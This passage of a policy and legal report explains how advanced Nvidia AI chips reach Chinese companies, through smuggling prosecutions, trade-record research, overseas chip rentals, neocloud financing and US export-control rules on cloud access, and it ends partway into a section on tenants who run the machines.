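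Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and an obstruction offence. Prosecutors had also accused him of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, as Tom's Hardware reported.

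Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026. The court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang is still a fugitive.

On 8 December 2026, the court unsealed a superseding indictment that replaces the earlier one, adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and brings Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, into the charges for the first time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the servers as diverted partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors say Shao financed purchases and coordinated the onward shipments (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia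 chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). They also allege that Shao's companies concealed the real customers, and that one of them develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

The new indictment also includes evidence bearing on what Liaw knew. Prosecutors say that in July 2025 Liaw texted Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for a new allocation of servers, and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" They also allege that he pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns to hurry their review. Both details come from Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Shao is apparently in China and not in US custody. Megaspeed has called its business "legitimate and lawful", and prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

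The Justice Department's account of the route describes a stop in Taiwan, a rented warehouse, and repacking in or near an unnamed country, but does not mention a free trade zone. A zone would have been convenient for the repacking, though an ordinary warehouse could also have been used. The EAR would apply the same way in either case.

### Cases in Texas, Florida and Georgia

The Texas case, which investigators call Operation Gatekeeper, has produced the clearest admissions. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Investigators say Hsu and the company falsified shipping papers, misclassified the goods and hid the real recipients. They received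 more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. The court had scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

In the same operation, prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, with conspiring to violate export-control law, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle goods. Both allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Both cases were pending in December 2025 (Click2Houston, 2025). The chips went to China, Hong Kong and other restricted places. Because US export-control law treats Hong Kong as part of China, the scheme depended more on false paperwork than on a detour through an unrestricted hub.

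In a Florida case, prosecutors charged four US residents in November 2025 with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The front company was Janford Realtor, a Tampa firm that never took part in a property deal. One defendant's electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied the chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four planned exports. Two delivered 400 Nvidia A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

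The A100 is an older chip with a TPP of 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800. The completed exports therefore supplied far less computing power than the same number of H100s would have. Prosecutors say the group received over $3.89 million from China. In May 2026, the government was still seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s, according to Fortune (2026).

No chips moved in the Georgia case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, three men tried to buy servers from a California company in the names of businesses in Thailand. The first order, in October 2023, was for 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips, for about $170 million. One defendant, Tommy Shad English, signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

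The deal failed during ordinary compliance checks. English asked the seller to copy the other two men, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, into an email discussion. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the list. The chip manufacturer then tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not. English ordered another 500 servers for a second Thai company in April 2024, and that sale failed too. Prosecutors filed complaints against all three men in March 2026.

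The Justice Department did not report any goods in a free trade zone in its announcements on the Florida and Georgia cases. It mentioned Thailand and Malaysia as countries on a route or on an order form.

### What trade records add

Prosecutions show only the networks that investigators have caught. C4ADS, a nonprofit research group in Washington, looked for others in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. In September 2026, it described three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China (C4ADS 2026).

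The first is direct buying by Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, or about $30,000 a chip, a believable price for a high-end accelerator. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers lacked the usual credentials. One contract in C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), for a medical AI platform at Peking University, combines Nvidia networking equipment with hardware from Dell and Huawei. C4ADS flagged it for the networking equipment, which is also under US export controls. Such records are good evidence that an institution agreed to buy a restricted product, but they rarely show how the product entered the country.

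The second pathway bears most directly on transit hubs. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. (The third concerns who owns Megaspeed.)

The 50 shipments together were worth about as much as the single cargo that Malaysian customs opened in June 2026. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, $13.4 million would buy about 360 chips. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025.

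Much of the difference arises because C4ADS counted only chips named in the available documents. A search for Nvidia products would have missed the Kuala Lumpur cargo, which was declared as computer components, as well as relabelled servers and transshipments that a hub leaves out of its trade figures. The 50 shipments are therefore probably a sample from the least careful traders, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

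Trade records can also overstate diversion. A customs entry repeats the shipper's description, so an entry that lists an H100 does not prove that the box contained one. Entries also don't normally show whether anyone had a licence, who finally used the chip, or what the exporter knew. When C4ADS calls shipments "diverted", it is inferring this from the product and the route. The inference is reasonable because few sellers had licences to send these chips to China in those years, but a prosecutor would need much more evidence.

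Other investigations using similar data found signs of transit through some of the same countries. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, that went through Vietnam and Malaysia to two Chinese companies. On the Vietnamese route, the intermediary and the Chinese buyer had almost the same name. In an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips. These findings support the general pattern, though the groups' data may include some of the same shipments.

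C4ADS's summary refers to transshipment through Southeast Asian trade networks and does not mention free trade zones. Across the prosecutions, the seizure and the trade data, Kuala Lumpur airport is the only place where officials have publicly reported servers that appeared to be restricted inside a free trade zone. Other servers may have passed through a zone without being recorded, but on the public evidence, the common element in these routes is a country where the buyer could take delivery without attracting attention.

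### Why prosecutors charge fraud or smuggling

Singapore charges fraud because the US chip controls are not part of its law, but lying to a supplier can be a crime there. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant dishonestly made a false statement to the supplier, but not that a chip exceeded a TPP threshold, that BIS would have required a licence, or that the server ended up in China.

In the United States, prosecutors usually charge an export offence as well. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act. A criminal conviction under it requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Other charges cover different parts of the same scheme and can still lead to a conviction if the jury has doubts about the export charge. Smuggling covers knowingly sending goods out of the country illegally. Conspiracy to defraud the United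 States can cover deceiving a government agency, for example by showing replicas to an inspector. Because a conspiracy is an agreement, prosecutors can charge one even when nothing was shipped, as in Georgia.

| Offence | Where prosecutors have used it | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation | Singapore, over statements to suppliers | 20 years |
| Consenting to a company's money laundering | Singapore, against Shi | 10 years |
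| Violating the Export Control Reform Act, or conspiring to | Super Micro and Florida cases | 20 years |
| Smuggling | Texas and Florida cases | 10 years |
| Conspiracy to smuggle | Super Micro case | 5 years |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Super Micro case | 5 years |
| Money laundering | Florida case | 20 years |
| Unlawful export activities | Texas case | 5 years |

The last row probably refers to false export filings, since a five-year maximum is far below the penalty for violating the Export Control Reform Act. If so, Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling and filing false paperwork, although the case was about export controls.

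The smuggling charge covers only goods that leave the United States. A server built in Taiwan and sold from Singapore to a Chinese buyer may never touch US soil, so the charge would not apply, though the sale can still be an illegal reexport under the EAR. This may be one reason prosecutors in the Super Micro case emphasise that the $510 million worth of servers were assembled in the United States.

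Much of the evidence is outside Singapore. Singapore's prosecutors need records from Dell, Super Micro and Asus to establish what the buyers told the companies and which chips the servers held. They need Malaysian records to show that Aperia did not keep the machines. Singapore asked the US and Malaysian authorities for help in 2025, and has since complained of getting little help from the US in one investigation. According to AsiaOne, its home affairs ministry said in November 2026 that it had sought information relating to Super Micro.

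That information could complicate the prosecution, because a defendant could argue that a supplier was not deceived if people inside it knew where its servers were going. The published US charges against Liaw make such a defence easier to imagine, though they do not link Liaw to the Aperia orders.

US prosecutors have to prove both the route the servers took and the defendant's state of mind. Private messages have often been their best evidence of state of mind. In the Georgia case, the complaint quotes a conversation in which Zheng allegedly told Kelly not to mention China in a sales pitch, then assured him that nobody could use their conversation as evidence. Evidence of the route is harder to get. American investigators cannot search a Malaysian warehouse without Malaysia's agreement, and courts generally need foreign business records to arrive through formal channels, which can take months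 or years.

Prosecutors also need custody of the defendants. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so Shao may never stand trial if he stays there. Customs officers in Kuala Lumpur hold the servers but have not publicly named a suspect. The manufacturer could use the serial numbers to identify the first buyer. To find the intended recipient, investigators may need help from the government of the destination country, which may have wanted the chips to arrive.

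## How Chinese companies rent AI chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent AI chips abroad, without importing servers, by contracting with a firm that already owns chips outside China or will buy them for the purpose. Such rentals were largely lawful until November 2026, so companies have often confirmed parts of them, and one deal became public through a stock-market filing. Many other details come from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times or Bloomberg.

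### Forms of rental

Many of the companies that rent AI chips to Chinese firms are neoclouds, whose main business is buying these chips and renting out their computing power. A neocloud can put its servers in another company's data center and pay for space, electricity and cooling, an arrangement called colocation. According to Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 84% of Southeast Asia's data centers are used for colocation. In the United States, by contrast, companies built 48% of operating data center capacity for their own use.

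| Form of rental | Who owns the chips | Who owns the building | Who operates the machines | Who controls the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cloud | The cloud provider | The provider or a colocation landlord | The provider | The provider runs the base system, and the tenant runs its own programs on top |
| Reserved cluster | The provider | The provider or a colocation landlord | The provider | The same split, but the tenant has a fixed block of chips for months or years |
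| Bare-metal rental | The provider | The provider or a colocation landlord | The provider, which handles power, cooling and repairs | The tenant, from the operating system up |
| Cluster built for one tenant | A neocloud, which buys them once it has a tenant | Often a colocation landlord | The neocloud | Depends on the contract |

Customers who rent AI chips by the hour can stop the same day. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers have also reserved much of Southeast Asia's computing power in contracts of five to seven years.

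The forms can overlap, since a neocloud may rent out a single-tenant cluster as bare metal or with its own software on top. Aolani, a neocloud founded in Singapore in 2023, uses software from the US company Rafay on some of its newest machines. Customers set up their own clusters and virtual machines, while the operator sets policies and can see how customers use the system, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72*. An operator that rents out bare metal normally sees less, because the tenant installs everything that runs on the chips.

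Chinese customers have also rented from the largest US cloud companies. Before the November 2026 rule, The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, access to Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia offered the same service. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

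Renting chips inside the United States was legal too. Tan thinks Chinese companies mostly avoided it because the US government can gather intelligence more easily there, though he has little direct evidence of their motives.

Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese companies can get Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia "either by buying computing power or installing their own server cabinets". For restricted chips, the headquarters test meant that these companies needed a licence to install their own servers but not to buy computing power.

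### One training job, from contract to finished model

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, according to the Wall Street Journal article that publicized the case, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). If each server held eight chips, that would be about 2,400 chips.

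In an earlier attempt, the company had worked through a subsidiary registered in Singapore, according to MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers*. This time, once the contract was in place, its engineers spent more than two months in China preparing the data and tuning the training program. Large changes would have been harder to make once the data was abroad, and a tenant usually pays for rented servers even when they are doing no useful work.

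The Journal reported that the drives held a total of 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a total of 4.8 petabytes, sixty times as much, because it assumes that each drive held 80 terabytes. The largest hard drives then on the market held less than half that, so the Journal's figure is almost certainly right.

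Tom's Hardware reports that the company used drives because sending the data online without attracting attention would have taken too long. A steady one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 80 terabytes in about a week, so speed was probably not the main obstacle.

At the data center, the engineers copied the data onto the rented servers and started training. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, many thousands of times. It regularly saves a copy of the parameters in case a machine fails.

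DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024 on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. At that rate, the same training would take about seven weeks on 2,400 similar chips, the number in the Malaysian servers. Those servers could therefore have been used to train a capable model, although nobody has published what they produced.

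The engineers planned to take the finished model home, and MSPoweruser reports that they returned with its parameters, which take up much less space than the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 200 gigabytes and fits on one small drive. Once the tenant has the parameters, it no longer needs the rented chips unless it wants to train again.

According to Fortune, Malaysia's government was checking the story in June 2025. Asia Times later noted that the Journal had said the job did not appear to break any law.

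### Training abroad and running the model at home

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their most advanced models in Southeast Asia. The companies leased computing power from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models, and Doubao is ByteDance's. The operators said demand had grown since April 2025, when the United States tightened its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

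The account relies on industry sources and describes both models as trained on foreign chips "at least in part". It does not establish how much of any particular model's training took place in a Malaysian data center.

After training, the companies can run the models in China on chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier to spread across weaker chips than training. But Tom's Hardware reports that private user data cannot leave China, so a company that wants to refine a model on its Chinese users' conversations has to do so there.

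Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, described the arrangement to Asia Times, saying "you can export your data to train your model" and then import the result. He has an interest in the business because GDS still owns a quarter of DayOne, its former international arm, which has sites in places including Singapore, Johor and Greater Bangkok.

The November 2026 rule may reverse this division of work. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

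### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and H200.

The Wall Street Journal traced the deal through four companies, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises the chain:

1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California.
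2. Aivres looked for a tenant and found INF Tech.
3. INF Tech signed a rental contract with Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company.
4. Indosat bought 32 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million and had them in its Jakarta site by October 2025.

Each rack is a GB200 NVL72, a single machine with 72 chips, so the cluster's 32 racks hold 2,304 chips, which cost about $43,000 per chip. Indosat would not buy them until it had a customer.

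The companies were more willing to say that their business was legal than to confirm its details. INF Tech told the Journal that it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that foreign customers go through the same regulatory process whether they are American or Chinese. Nvidia said its compliance team clears partners before they receive shipments. The claim that Aivres found the tenant comes from unnamed sources.

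Two connections made the deal more controversial. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a US citizen who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Fudan reportedly had representatives at the negotiations, though only INF Tech signed. Some people also claim that Inspur, a Chinese technology company, partly owns Aivres, which does not disclose its owners. Inspur is on the US Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. INF Tech, Indosat and Fudan were not on the list.

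Tan argues that 2,300 Blackwells are enough to fine-tune a leading model (adapt an existing one with further training) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be true for the very largest models of 2026, but it is too strong as a general claim, because DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which are much slower than Blackwells.

In August 2026, Indosat moved on to a much larger project, helping to launch Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud it is developing with Nokia and Nvidia. Zankore signed for a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but had drawn none of it by early December, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

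### ByteDance and Aolani in Malaysia

The largest rental with a published chip count is ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two were working to install about 500 GB200 NVL72 systems in Malaysia. Each system holds 72 B200 chips, for a total of about 36,000. A B200 has about two and a half times the TPP of an H100, so the cluster would match roughly 90,000 H100s. That is about a seventh of Epoch AI's central estimate for all the AI computing power smuggled to China through 2025.

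Unnamed sources gave the number of systems and the likely cost of more than $2.5 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster*, they also said Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster and buy the servers through Aivres. Reuters, citing the Journal, reported that ByteDance planned to use the cluster for research outside China and to serve customers worldwide.

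Nvidia said publicly that it had no objection to the arrangement and considered it consistent with US export controls, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia was the seller, however, and its statement does not mean BIS had approved the arrangement. Aolani told Reuters that it followed the rules.

An Aolani spokesman told the Journal that the company was then running about $100 million of hardware, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. The ByteDance cluster would therefore cost at least 25 times as much as Aolani's existing hardware. It would cost about $5 million a rack, compared with about $3.1 million in Jakarta. The larger figure may include networking and other equipment, or prices may have risen.

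By July 2026, Aolani was deploying software on GB200 systems, so at least some of the hardware existed. In September, Aolani (2026) announced an agreement with Nvidia for another 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. All its earlier projects would therefore account for about 26,000 chips, some 10,000 fewer than the reported ByteDance cluster alone. The planned cluster may have shrunk, or Aolani's total may exclude part of it. Aolani did not mention ByteDance in the announcement.

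Aolani then signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reported in October that this would bring its planned capacity there to as much as 580 megawatts by 2027, up from about 80 megawatts committed in 2026. A letter of intent usually doesn't oblige a company to buy. A month later, the banks behind a $480 million loan to Aolani were reconsidering it.

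### Other sites, from Norway to Thailand

ByteDance rents more than 2,000 B200s in Norway from Nscale, a British neocloud. The evidence is unusually good because Nscale had to describe its business when it applied to list its shares in the United States. The main filing did not name ByteDance, but a supporting document named a significant customer called Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Morales also reports that the deal helped Nscale win contracts worth billions of dollars from Microsoft and the US AI developer Anthropic.

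In Japan, the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips, according to Tan. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan were under review by November 2026. She adds that US rules might also apply to ByteDance's data centers in Finland.

PaleBlueDot, a California neocloud, has been seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea that would serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Two unnamed people told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that lenders were asking whether the site needs a US licence. ByteDance was also in talks in early 2026 about more chips in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

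The public evidence for Thailand is less specific. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of data center capacity in Thailand, as in Malaysia, has Chinese owners or tenants. No public register lists tenants, so her estimate relies on those that are known. It also covers whole data centers, including ordinary servers that the US does not restrict. The estimate therefore cannot show that a particular Chinese company is training models on restricted chips in Thailand.

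### How one contract pays for a cluster

A neocloud with $100 million of hardware cannot normally borrow billions on its own record, so it signs a tenant first and borrows from banks against the tenant's promise to pay. It uses the loan to buy chips and repays it with the rent.

If a neocloud borrowed $2 billion towards a $2.5 billion cluster of 36,000 chips, and repaid it in equal annual instalments over five years at 8% interest, it would owe about $500 million a year. That is about $1.60 per chip for every hour of the year, before electricity, staff, rent for the building, or any profit. A tenant that commits for five years, and pays whether or not it uses the chips, makes the neocloud's income predictable. If the tenant leaves after two years, the neocloud still owes about $1.3 billion and has to find another tenant for two-year-old chips.

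This is why the length of the contract and the size of the tenant matter. Tencent's $1.2 billion comes to $80,000 a chip. On the reported figures, Aolani's hardware would cost about $69,000 a chip. If Aolani charged a similar total per chip, one contract would cover the equipment, though perhaps not all the interest and electricity.

Large loans are usually syndicated, meaning that a few banks promise the money and then sell parts of the debt to other lenders. Syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centers have reached $48 billion since 2023. Banks from the region provided 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%, according to Garcia Herrero. She also reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of a loan to ByteDance itself, reportedly for data centers in Southeast Asia, which suggests that the largest tenants can provide some of the money themselves.

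Nvidia sometimes reduces the risk for lenders. Its September agreement with Aolani includes revenue sharing and credit support. It also promised to buy computing capacity that Zankore cannot sell, up to 100 megawatts for six years, according to Faisal (2026) in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*.

| Party | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tenant | Chips it cannot buy, without paying for them all up front | Losing access if the rules or the provider's policy change |
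| Neocloud | Rapid growth on borrowed money | Owing the debt after its main tenant leaves |
| Building owner | Years of rent | Empty space and power it has already reserved |
| Nvidia and server makers | Sales that depend on Chinese demand | Tighter export controls, and payouts on any guarantees |
| Lenders | Interest and fees | A default, with used chips as security |

Host countries gain construction work, electricity sales and some tax revenue. In promotional statements, YCO Cloud (2026), Aolani's partner in the Philippines, expects their project to encourage local innovation and strengthen the national economy, and Aolani says it will serve local businesses. A cluster that one foreign tenant has reserved for five years has little computing power left for a Malaysian university or start-up. The region's banks have also lent heavily to the industry, so a host country can bear part of the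 loss when a tenant leaves.

### When the tenant becomes a liability

*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by early November 2026, Nvidia was telling cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nscale would have missed that target in 2025, when 73% of its revenue came from one ByteDance subsidiary. On 19 November, BIS's new rule began requiring licences for some data centers with Chinese tenants. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC, companies that sell Nvidia chips then told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies.

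A Chinese tenant's long contract had been the main reason to lend. Now it was a reason to hesitate, because a refused licence could end the rent while the loan still had years to run. Bloomberg identified four loans, worth $7.8 billion together, that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, describes three of them:

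- Bridge Data Centres, which the US investment firm Bain Capital backs, wants $6.6 billion for Malaysian sites that ByteDance and others use.
- Aolani wants $480 million. Singapore's DBS is the lead arranger, and five lenders discussed pulling out.
- Digital Halo wants $372 million. Its Malaysian data center serves Alibaba, and one bank has decided not to take part.

The fourth is probably a $300 million loan for a Thai data center, which would bring the total to almost exactly $7.8 billion. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) reports that a private credit fund has withdrawn its support for that loan. It also reports that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, has paused its plans to list shares in the US.

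Citigroup and JPMorgan had added an export-control clause to the Bridge loan by 18 November (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*). The clause makes Bridge responsible for compliance and could let the lenders declare a default. Singapore lawyer Manoj Purush told Reuters that other lenders may refuse to release money for chips until the borrower has a US licence. He also expects data centers to ask customers who the end users of the computing power will be.

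The rule does not explain every delay. The banks behind Zankore's loan had planned to finish selling it on by the end of October, almost three weeks before the rule took effect. Faisal reports that they were also waiting for Nvidia to settle the terms of its promise. AsiaOne reports that lenders still see good profits in the region with the right borrowers.

Some operators are trying to replace their Chinese customers. Thousands of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centers with Chinese tenants. Stan reports that Asian data centers are seeking US customers and that B300 rents have fallen by about 7% in a month. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. Purush points out that an operator that loses its tenant may still have to pay for reserved power,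 construction and interest. It may therefore accept a lower rent to keep the chips running.

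## Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

The legal position that made these rentals possible dates from January 2009. A company had asked BIS whether the EAR applied to "grid and cloud computing", in which customers send data over the internet to be processed on someone else's machines. BIS replied with an advisory opinion, a letter applying the regulations to the facts the requester described.

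BIS concluded that providing computing capacity is a service that is not subject to the EAR. The regulations control the movement of "items", which are goods, software and technology (technical know-how, such as designs and instructions). A provider that lets a customer use its computers sends the customer none of these. Shipping an H100 to a data center in Malaysia may need a licence because the chip is an item, but under the 2009 opinion the data center could sell time on it to a customer in Beijing.

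BIS answered several related questions in the same letter:

- If the provider sends the customer software that is subject to the EAR, or non-public manuals or technical help, that is an export.
- The provider is not the exporter of results that a customer computes and takes abroad, because the customer gets the main benefit from them.
- The provider does not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

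The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that BIS had made cloud users responsible for compliance and had addressed only a few situations.

BIS extended the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign customer who runs a program on a US server sends in data and gets processed data back, so the program is not exported, though technology may be. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that this customer uses the program exactly as if it were on a local hard drive. The same puzzle arises when a foreign customer rents a chip.

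### How far the 2009 letter reaches

BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. In the case it considered, customers ran set programs on their own data, the provider could not see which programs they ran, and the work moved among machines in a large pool.

At the time, an exception called APP let companies export some powerful computers without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, either physically or "computationally". BIS said this condition could still apply to a computer used for a cloud service, but not when the service drew on many machines at once and nobody could tell which one a particular customer was using.

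A cluster built for one tenant is different because everyone involved knows which machines the tenant uses. BIS never said that renting out such a cluster was an export. But the APP answer shows that, as early as 2009, BIS could restrict remote use by attaching a condition to a computer's shipment.

Most lawyers nevertheless read the opinions broadly. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), until November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from giving users remote access to chips from places where sending the chips would have needed a licence.

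### Rentals that could break the rules anyway

A separate part of the EAR restricts the activities of "US persons", including American citizens and companies, even when they don't send anyone an item. BIS explained in 2009 that they need a licence for any service, including cloud computing, that they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. BIS has since extended these controls to military intelligence.

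The Entity List restricts the supply of items to named parties. Computing time is not an item, so listing a party did not clearly prevent it from renting chips, though it did restrict any controlled software or technical help that came with the rental. Treasury Department sanctions can go further because they can ban services as well as goods.

The closest BIS came to restricting AI rentals before November 2026 was a two-page policy statement in May 2025, issued as it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2025) listed three activities that might need a licence:

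- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country
- transferring chips that a provider already has, within the same country, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training
- as a US person, providing support or services that will help with such training

Under the introductory sentence, all three may require a licence only when there is knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This is narrower than a ban on training models for Chinese companies. For example, a Malaysian data center training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not meet that condition.

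The condition is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which might draft advertisements for one user and analyse intercepted messages for another. A host usually cannot know who will use the model years later. But it might know that a tenant has military customers, and the statement makes ignoring that riskier.

The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the May 2025 guidance was not an official rule, while a legal note on Mondaq argued that it gave exporters "knowledge" that could itself trigger licence requirements. Both can be right, because BIS had not created a new offence, but a seller who had read the warning would find it harder to claim that they did not recognise the significance of a tenant's military links.

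BIS also warned foreign companies that it might add them to the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if the models "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses, even if the foreign companies had not violated the EAR. Many general-purpose models could support such uses, so a neocloud could lose access to Nvidia chips because of a lawful contract.

### When a tenant becomes an end user

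Before November 2026, the legality of an ordinary commercial rental depended largely on how BIS defined "end user" and "in-country transfer." BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) counts a change of either end use or end user as an in-country transfer.

A tenant uses the chips but does not normally receive them. If the definition of end user requires both, the host remains the end user, and signing a new tenant does not transfer the chips. But a change of end *use* also counts as a transfer, and BIS could argue that a cluster's use changes when it goes from serving many local businesses to training one Chinese company's model. The host could answer that it uses the chips to sell computing time in both cases.

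Suppose that in 2025 a Malaysian company owns a cluster of H100s and rents it to a company headquartered in Beijing that has no known military connection. The 2009 and 2014 opinions do not settle any of the variations below, so the answers are interpretations of the definitions.

#### A sole tenant for the chips' whole life

The Beijing company reserves all the chips for five years, after which they will be worth little, so renting them is economically close to buying them. But legally, the Malaysian company received the chips and still holds them. It can cut off the Beijing company if it stops paying, and it keeps whatever value the chips have left at the end.

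Whether the original sale needed a licence is a harder question. If the Malaysian company ordered the chips only after the tenant had signed, the server maker may have known whom they were for, and the headquarters test applies to chips "destined for" a Chinese company. But BIS's May 2025 statement is good evidence against reading the test that broadly. BIS would have had no reason to limit its warning to weapons and military intelligence if supplying a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese customers had always needed a licence.

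#### A tenant who runs the machines

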